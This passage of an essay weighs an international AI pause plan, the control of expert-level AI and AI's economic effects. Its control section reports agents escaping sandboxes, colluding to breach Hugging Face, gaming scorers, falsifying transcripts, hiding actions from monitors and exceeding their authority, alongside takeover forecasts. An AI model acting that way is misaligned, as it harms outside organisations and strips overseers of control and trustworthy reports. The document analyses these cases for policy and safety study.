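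Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this argument depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive, and he doesn't know. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic. People who expect no such events could accept this just as readily. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because people have already ignored warning signs they once considered obvious.

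Greenblatt defends Plan A by arguing that it doesn't have to work perfectly. He thinks verification and transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly. But verification alone would only reveal a breach, so a partial version of the plan would still need a credible way to stop one.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. The attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down completely, which he thinks is more likely to succeed.

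### China's position

Plan A would also change the balance between the two countries that have to keep the agreement. China is now well behind the United States in compute and algorithms. Under the plan, it would catch up on algorithms, because companies would publish them, and close much of the gap in compute. Davidson fears that if the agreement then failed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race. If both sides destroyed their chips, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but keep the algorithms and probably the improved chip technology. It could also use its larger industrial base to rebuild.

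He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator. But he doesn't consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because he expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. He would like a version that keeps the balance closer to today's.

Such a version might be impossible to negotiate. One critic Mowshowitz discusses expects China to accept equality in AI but not an agreement that makes American superiority permanent. Another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both critics are right, no terms would satisfy both governments. Mowshowitz thinks the gains from a deal could still be large enough to change their minds. China's larger share of compute, which worries Davidson, may persuade it to sign.

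Unequal growth could also undermine an agreement after the United States and China had signed it. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and China would have good reason to fear it. Plan A would confine AI-driven industry to the monitored economic zones to prevent this.

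### How long such agreements last

Arms control offers some evidence about how long rivals can keep such promises. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 1994 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, apart from a gap of about a year. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only from January 2016 until the United States withdrew in May 2018.

Plan A's agreement would have to last from about 2030 until the handover around 2040. It would easily do so if it lasted as long as the START treaties. If it lasted only as long as the Iran agreement, it would collapse in the spring of 2032. By Davidson's method, the world would then have about 40 times as much AI compute as in 2030, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take less than four weeks.

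Two examples are too few to estimate the odds that a pause would hold, but they suggest what to watch for. The START treaties limited both sides, as Plan A would. The Iran agreement mainly limited one country's nuclear programme, and it fell apart after a new American president took office. Americans would vote for a president in 2032 and 2036, before the planned handover, and either winner could abandon the Plan A agreement.

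The nuclear record may also make an AI pause look safer than it would be. During a pause, one secret project might gain a decisive advantage within weeks, which neither Russia nor the United States could have done by building more warheads when Russia suspended New START.

Kokotajlo thinks Americans have a domestic political reason to limit AI that they never had with nuclear weapons. A president could use superintelligence, but not a nuclear arsenal, to become dictator of the United States. This gives voters and legislators a motive to defend the pause, but it could give an ambitious president a motive to break it.

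## Whether expert-level AI can be kept under control

Even if every government kept to the agreement, the AIs could still end the pause. An intermediate period requires systems that people can use without losing control of them, but in 2026 AI agents repeatedly did things nobody had authorised.

### What "controllable" means

Expert-level AI is controllable if it does useful work, stays within the authority people give it, and lets them stop and correct it. The definition includes usefulness because an AI that people are too afraid to switch on would be safe but have no effect on the world. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

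An AI is aligned if it has the goals its operators intend, and controlled if safeguards prevent it from achieving any conflicting goals it may have. A bank can safely employ a cashier who would like to steal, as long as two other people count the money. An honest cashier wouldn't need watching, but the bank can't observe honesty directly. Control is easier to test than alignment because people can inspect and attack the safeguards. It also depends on the setting, so the same AI might be controllable in a guarded data centre but not on an ordinary computer with internet access.

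### Why expert-level AI might be containable

Plan A depends on keeping AI under control during its pause. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AIs at the level of top human experts would be similar enough to today's for current alignment methods to keep working fairly well. He expects AIs to gradually become less aligned as they act more independently and get better at scheming. But the plan is meant to work even if the alignment methods fail. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each system and report anything suspicious to people, and people could also read the system's reasoning.

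Researchers would also build some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very strict conditions, to find out what such AIs could do. If those AIs were good enough at hacking or manipulation to escape, governments would know they had set the ceiling too high.

The claim that such controls could hold expert-level AI but not superintelligence depends largely on which weaknesses defenders can foresee. An AI no better than the best human experts should mostly find weaknesses that those experts, or similar AIs, could have found first, whereas a superintelligence might find some that no person would recognise.

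But "expert-level" describes each AI, not a billion of them working together. If one agent in a million exceeded its authority each day, a billion agents would cause 1,000 incidents a day. The safeguards wouldn't have to prevent every incident, but they would have to stop each one before it spread.

### Faults that stay hidden

The main objection is Kokotajlo's warning that a capable AI could hide a fault until it was too late to correct. An AI with the wrong goals that recognised a safety test would have good reason to pass it, so a pass wouldn't distinguish it from a trustworthy AI. He also told Rodriguez and Cox that developers can't test for some of the worst failures, because the failure would be the catastrophe.

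Control measures are meant to work whatever an AI's goals are, so hidden goals alone don't defeat them. Hidden abilities are a bigger problem. If researchers deliberately made an AI misaligned to test whether it could escape a data centre, and it performed below its best, they would conclude that the data centre was more secure than it was.

Rodriguez gave Kokotajlo the natural reply that developers can find and fix faults in weaker systems as they go. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

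This approach works when a fault is visible, does little damage and leads somebody to act. It fails if the AI hides the fault, if staff see it but don't understand it, or if the first serious failure is irreversible. It can also fail if a more capable model arrives before developers have finished correcting the last one.

Correcting one fault can also create another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying the behaviour might stem from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

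### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known failure of control began during an OpenAI test in July 2026 that measured how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, but between 11 and 13 July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained limited private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

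Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, while others refused to join.

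Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

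OpenAI then stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. Staff must now halt the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is much better than eight days, but an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person, as Kokotajlo expects of expert-level AI, would do two days' worth of human thinking in that time.

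### Other incidents and a second pause

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that mistakenly gave its models internet access. Hindustan Times describes the outcomes:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional company as its target but got into a real one with a similar name, where it copied users' data and erased records.
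- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unauthorised actions. Its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

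Meta has had a similar problem. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists five known cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta left their test environments and reached outside organisations. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Their actions included an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026).

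OpenAI's new safeguards didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During that pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the July breach, which came from a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

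During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found, and that it found no easy way for the agents to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October.

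Three weeks later METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

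California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested its models without adequate safeguards. The state's attorney general called the July breach "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled out one company for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

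### How much the cases prove

OpenAI had left much of its protection off before the July breach, so the breach is weaker evidence against control than it would be if those protections had been on. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents had written much of their reasoning in readable language, so a monitor could have detected what they were doing.

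OpenAI describes these protections as ways to reduce misalignment. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects to that wording. The objection is reasonable for monitoring, which can stop a harmful action even if the AI is still disposed to take it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The cases are more troubling as evidence about the people in charge, because a leading company didn't use available safeguards that would probably have worked. Plan A would remove much of the pressure to hurry and let outsiders see what companies were doing, which should make such lapses rarer. But it would have to prevent them for years, with far more agents.

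Those agents would be more capable too. The models involved in July were well below the level at which Plan A would pause, yet they found previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested and approved. Better AI will also help the defenders. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. People would then have to trust the AIs guarding the others. METR already had to leave much of its analysis of the July records to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable".

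In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some of the record of what they did. The falsifications METR saw were small and meant for the automated scorer, but they could also have misled a person reading the transcripts. This shows that current AI can conceal what it does. It doesn't show that any of the agents had a lasting plan to deceive OpenAI, though a successful plan would leave little evidence.

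Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes the incident in more alarming terms than METR's report does. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company within another six months. They could then draw in newer models and gradually take over the company's work. She fears there may not be another warning this clear, because the July agents made little effort to hide from people and future agents might try harder.

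Amodei made a similar forecast in September, warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026).

Cotra's percentage is a judgement about severity, not a measured probability. The July agents cooperated for days to improve their test scores. To take over a company, they would need to pursue a shared aim for months while its staff looked for them. Nobody has seen agents do that, but they went from cheating on tests individually to attacking a company in a group of 700 in only about six months.

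### How developers rate the risk

Developers' assessments of their current models are less alarming than these forecasts. Anthropic, for example, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low in its August risk report. OpenAI, however, says in its account of the breach that today's models already make loss-of-control incidents possible.

A low rating for today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one.

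The ratings also depend on evidence that companies collect about themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

Outside investigators also face limits. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine in July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its editing and redaction decisions.

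METR now wants independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed. Without such access, outsiders may be able to confirm that a company stopped its agents, but not that it fixed the cause of the misbehaviour.

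## Output, jobs and wages in the intermediate period

If people keep expert-level AI under control, its effect on output and jobs will depend largely on the work it can't do. Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the example of a nurse, who checks on patients, draws blood, records vital signs and orders supplies. AI might take over the records and the ordering, and help write discharge instructions. But it can't bathe patients, so a hospital that automated all its paperwork would still need about as many people to do that.

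### The tasks that hold output back

Suppose a product takes one day of human work, and AI makes people x times as fast at 90% of it. The product then takes 0.9/x + 0.1 days, so each person produces

Y = 1/(0.9/x + 0.1)

times as much as before. If x is 10, output rises 5.3-fold. If x is a million, output still rises less than 10-fold, because the last part of the work takes a tenth of a day however fast the rest becomes. Even at x = 10, people spend more than half their time on what used to be a tenth of the job. Economists call this a weak-links model.

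How much AI can raise output depends on how much work it affects. If it affects half of all work, output can at most double. If it affects only 5%, output can rise by only about 5%, however good the AI is. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu limits AI's reach to about 5% of output, because tasks such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers have no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from. He also expects modest savings on the tasks AI does reach, so he predicts a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years.

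The formula assumes that people need every task in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. That is too strict, because when software gets cheaper, customers buy more of it and less of something else. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity at 0.5. With that value the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.9/√x + 0.1)², and the ceiling is ten times as high.

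| Speed-up on 90% of the work | Output with elasticity 0 | Output with elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 100 | 9.2-fold | 28-fold |
| 1,000 | 9.9-fold | 61-fold |
| Unlimited | 10-fold | 100-fold |

With an elasticity above 1, there would be no ceiling. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates on both sides of 1, so two economists could agree about what AI can do and still disagree widely about growth. The choice between an elasticity of 0 and 0.5 makes little difference for a tenfold speed-up, but it matters much more when AI is hundreds of times as fast as people.

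Both columns also assume that people can move freely to the tasks that remain. If an accountant loses her job and can't become a nurse, she adds no labor to those tasks, so output rises by less than the columns show.

### When robots can build robots

The ceiling disappears if machines can also do the last tenth of the work. Much of that work is physical, so the economy of the intermediate period depends on how long capable robots take to follow expert-level AI. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI able to do intellectual work could soon do physical work too, because building the necessary machinery is relatively straightforward. Using the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, the essay estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year, instead of every few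 decades.

The automated part of the economy would start small. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* models investors who put a fraction of the economy's output each year into factories staffed only by robots, which reinvest everything they make in more robots and factories. Call that fraction s. If the automated sector can double every year and the ordinary economy stays the same size, then after t years the sector's annual output is

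s × (2^t − 1)

times that of the ordinary economy. With 1% of output invested each year, the robot factories overtake everything else in about 6.7 years. With 10% they do so in about 3.5 years. Ten times the investment brings the date forward by only about three years, because most of the growth comes from the factories' own doubling.

The doubling time matters far more. If it were three years instead of one, and investors put in 1% of output, the robot sector would take 20 years to overtake the rest of the economy and would add less than a tenth to output during the first decade. Input-output tables can't establish which figure is right, because they describe established industries in which people fix whatever goes wrong, and they don't record how long it takes to open a mine or get permission for a power line. It is also doubtful, on present evidence, that robots will be easy to build.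 AI Frontiers notes that robots still struggle to fold laundry, even though AI passes medical licensing exams.

### Wages before and after full automation

In the weak-links model, automation raises wages as long as people do the scarce part of the work. If a unit of output takes a day of human work and machines take over 90% of that work almost for free, a day of human work can be worth ten units instead of one.

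Workers receive that gain only if machines are plentiful. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models, firms can always build more machines in the long run, so competition keeps the return on machines at its usual level and all the gains go to workers as wages. But over a few years, machines are scarce and their owners keep much of the gain.

The result changes once a robot can do the remaining tenth. Suppose a robot can do a person's full day of work at a cost of two units of output. No employer would pay a person more than that, so the wage falls from ten units to two, which is still twice what it was before automation. If the robot costs half a unit, the wage falls to half its level before automation. Robots that build robots would keep lowering that cost until it depended mainly on energy, materials and land. Some people might still earn more, because customers want a human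 nurse or musician even when a machine is cheaper.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Once AI can do everything, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Workers' share of total income approaches zero, though their pay can still rise. For example, if output rose 100-fold and total wages doubled, a 60% share would fall to 1.2%.

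Wages could also fall before machines do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy where AI gradually takes over increasingly complex tasks. If some tasks always remain too complex for AI, people still have work and wages can keep rising. If task complexity has an upper limit, AI reaches it after about 20 years in one scenario and five in another, and wages collapse.

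Until then, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, while new machines make those tasks more valuable. If automation outpaces investment, too many people compete for the work that is left, and wages could collapse even while the economy grows quickly. Growth in these scenarios reaches 18% a year, according to AI Frontiers, which would double the economy about every four years.

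### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and Charles Jones, another leading growth economist, wrote their 2026 paper with three co-authors for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI. They applied a weak-links model to the United States up to 2030. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). People who lose these jobs look for new ones, mostly in occupations that AI doesn't directly affect, such as construction and electrical work.

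Most of the figures below come from the paper. The job-loss figures come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and two of the unemployment rates come from Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
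| Employment in cognitive occupations | Slightly lower | About 4% lower | More than 20% lower |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6–5% | 12% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. This is the weak-links result for wages, in which the gains go to people who do the scarce physical work.

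The economy is 32% larger, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so their total income stays about the same. Owners of capital receive practically all the extra output.

The gains for electricians depend on the assumption that robotics will not progress rapidly, which is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. They also leave out several ways individual workers could do worse. In their model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, but in practice people who change occupation usually lose the value of their experience. The model also has no recession in which unemployed people spend less and cause further job losses.

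Even in the extreme scenario, AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still needs physical work such as experiments. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, including the feedback within AI companies. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about how quickly AI would improve and spread, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

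### What economists expect

Most economists expect less growth than that, even from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey that the institute ran with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public.

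The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most intellectual and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, a 47% chance.

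The forecasters' median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year, taking all possibilities into account, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The country last sustained 3.5% growth for ten years between 1992 and 2001. They expected unemployment of 6% in the rapid scenario, half the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

Economists expected a larger effect on the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, it falls to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. AI accounts for about half of the fall to 55%, or some 10 million jobs, and an ageing population accounts for most of the rest. Taking all scenarios into account, they expected 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, according to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*.

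A growth rate of 3.5% seems low for a world in which machines can do nearly everything. After 25 years, the economy would be about 55% larger than if it had grown at 1.7%, the long-run rate that official and private forecasters usually assume. In the weak-links formula, AI could produce that gain by doing about 35% of today's work for free, with the rest unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 20% would be enough. The economists must therefore expect something to keep machines out of most work for decades after they can do it.

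The economists gave several reasons for doubting that growth would be very fast. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, some pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, though none of those technologies could do nearly all human work. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. Some also expected trade wars and an ageing population to offset part of the gain from AI.

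The economists' 80% intervals for 2050 in the rapid scenario were wide, running from 1% to 7% for annual growth and from 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force. In the full paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. But the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030, so some of the disagreement about 2050 may come from different beliefs about how AI will improve over the following twenty years.

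Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to explode, but they share the economists' doubts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable guess. If other sources supplied 2% a year, AI would have to triple output over 15 years to bring growth up to 10%. By the weak-links formula, making 90% of all work about four times as fast would be enough. Such a speedup seems possible for desk work once AI is at expert level, but if half of all work were physical and robots made no progress, AI could at most double output. Moll and Imas are therefore much more likely to be right if robots lag far behind AI.

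### Growth of 30% a year and more

Some models produce far higher growth because they assume that the extra output from AI funds more investment in AI. In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investment buys compute, and research makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Together these let AI automate more tasks, which raises output and funds further investment. The model also makes very rapid expansion expensive, because factories and data centres are hard to build quickly. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists GATE's result as about 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

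Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI's newsletter, that growth surges occur in the GATE model more easily than expected, and they recommend moderate optimism. Users choose GATE's assumptions about technology and obstacles, so the model can show what would follow if enough compute could automate most work, but it provides no evidence that compute can do so.

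Official forecasts often leave this possibility out, and those that do are of little use for predicting the intermediate period. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would lead to explosive growth, but it studies only specialised systems. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect 40% of the American economy but will raise output by only 1.5% by 2035.

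Plan A predicts the fastest growth of all. The AI Futures Project calculates that world output would rise about 200-fold during the 2030s. That averages 70% growth a year, or one doubling every 16 months. The project thinks output would grow even faster without the limits on AI and robots in the scenario's international agreement. A footnote in the scenario called the rise "200x orders of magnitude", which a reader pointed out must be a mistake, since it would mean a 1 followed by 200 zeros.

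Automating desk work alone couldn't produce such growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise 200-fold only if the tasks left to people make up less than about 7% of today's work. With an elasticity of zero, the limit is 0.5%. Plan A therefore requires robots to take over almost all physical work within the decade. Its average growth is somewhat slower than the yearly doubling estimated from the input-output tables. Doubling every year would multiply output about 1,000-fold in ten years.

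Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that in this scenario, 60 million AI agents are running continuously at 20 times human speed by 2033, causing unemployment. Together they would do as many hours of thinking as about 5 billion people working 40 hours a week, more than the world's workforce. Most people would then depend on income other than wages, so the plan also gives every citizen a dividend.

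The forecasts cover different periods and measure different things, so the table below gives each in its own terms.

| Forecast | Predicted effect | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.71% higher after ten years | AI reaches about 5% of output |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Output 1.5% higher by 2035 | AI affects 40% of output, with small gains |
| Economists, all scenarios | Growth of 2.5% a year | AI improves a lot but spreads slowly |
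| Economists, rapid progress | Growth of 3.5% a year | AI can do most work by 2030 but spreads slowly |
| Moll and Imas | Growth of 4–5% a year for 10–15 years | Capabilities explode, but output responds slowly |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Growth of 15% a year by 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work, without new robots |
| Korinek and Suh, fastest case | Growth of up to 18% a year | AI eventually does every task |
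| *GATE* | About 30 points of extra growth a year | More compute automates more work and pays for more compute |
| Plan A | About 70% a year on average in the 2030s | Robots do almost all physical work |

Acemoglu's 0.71% is a total over ten years, while Korinek's 18% is an annual rate, so the 25-fold gap that AI Frontiers describes understates the difference. After ten years, the economy would be more than five times as large if it grew 18% a year, but less than 1% larger under Acemoglu's estimate.

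Growth figures may also understate AI's economic impact. As machine-made goods become cheap, they make up a smaller share of spending, and people spend more on services that stay expensive, such as nursing and education. The economist William Baumol described this effect long before modern AI. Software output could rise a thousandfold while overall economic growth depended mainly on hospitals and schools.

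### What the data show so far

AI is spreading quickly, but most firms and workers still make little use of it. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that pace it would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms. Only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of forecasts about work. Some people probably use it without knowing, because companies build it into ordinary software.

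Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of around 30% from using AI in programming and customer service but no sign of AI in figures for the whole economy, according to Moneywise. Both findings are consistent with the weak-links model. If those two kinds of work made up 5% of the economy, a 30% gain in them would raise total output by about 1.2%. Over three years, that would be 0.4% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in growth. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and its economists now expect the boom to start in 2027.

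The clearest evidence that AI may be affecting jobs concerns young workers. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. In their August 2026 update, the gap had grown to 19%, though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Karger and colleagues point out that wages in the exposed jobs rose in the original study, which suggests that firms were hiring fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff.

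Other studies cast doubt on AI as the cause. Karger and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark in 2025, but it had no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.
- Martha Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable.
- Davis found in 2026 that employment in the most exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

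The Danish study is the strongest evidence against a large effect, because it compares individual employers. If AI were eliminating beginners' jobs, firms that used it should have cut more of those jobs than firms that didn't. That argument is weaker if the other firms also stopped hiring because they expected to adopt AI soon. The study also dates from 2025, before companies had agents that could work alone for many hours, so it can't rule out a later effect.

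Workers' share of American income also fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, though this measure differs from the one Anthropic's scenarios use. Axios notes that the share was already shrinking. The record low is consistent with AI shifting income to owners of capital, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change.

Taken together, the data fit Anthropic's modest scenario best, but they can't yet rule out the other two, because almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Suppose AI raised output by 0.25% in 2025. Whether that gain then doubled every year or grew by 0.25 points a year, it would be 0.5% in 2026, too small to see in national statistics. By 2030, it would be 8% if it doubled every year, about as much as in the substantial scenario, but only 1.5% if it grew by 0.25 points a year, about the same as in the modest scenario.

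Data on individual industries could reveal the difference sooner than data on total output would. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads through heavily regulated fields such as health care, and whether research output starts to grow with spending on compute rather than with the number of scientists. It also suggests comparing wages across occupations. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and teachers' pay does not, AI is automating only the easier tasks, as Acemoglu expects.

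Capable AI alone would not be enough to cause mass unemployment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says forecasts of mass unemployment rest on three premises: AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks within a decade, employers will quickly replace workers with it, and too few new jobs will appear. Progress since 2025 has made the first premise much more plausible, but adoption figures give only limited support to the second. Evidence on the third is the hardest to get because new occupations can take years to appear in official statistics. Displaced workers would need new jobs before then.

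## How the gains could be shared

If machines did nearly all the work, people who own no machines could share in the output in only three ways. They could receive a share of the ownership, the government could tax the owners and pass on the money, or prices could fall so far that a small income bought a great deal. But falling prices wouldn't help someone with no wages, shares or benefits, who couldn't buy a car even if robots built it for $500.

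### A tax system built on wages

The US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. Personal income and payroll taxes bring in 84% of federal revenue, according to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, and although personal income includes some dividends and capital gains, most of it is wages. When a company replaces an employee with AI, the government loses the tax on that salary and may have to pay unemployment benefits. It gains tax on the company's extra profit, but usually at a lower rate.

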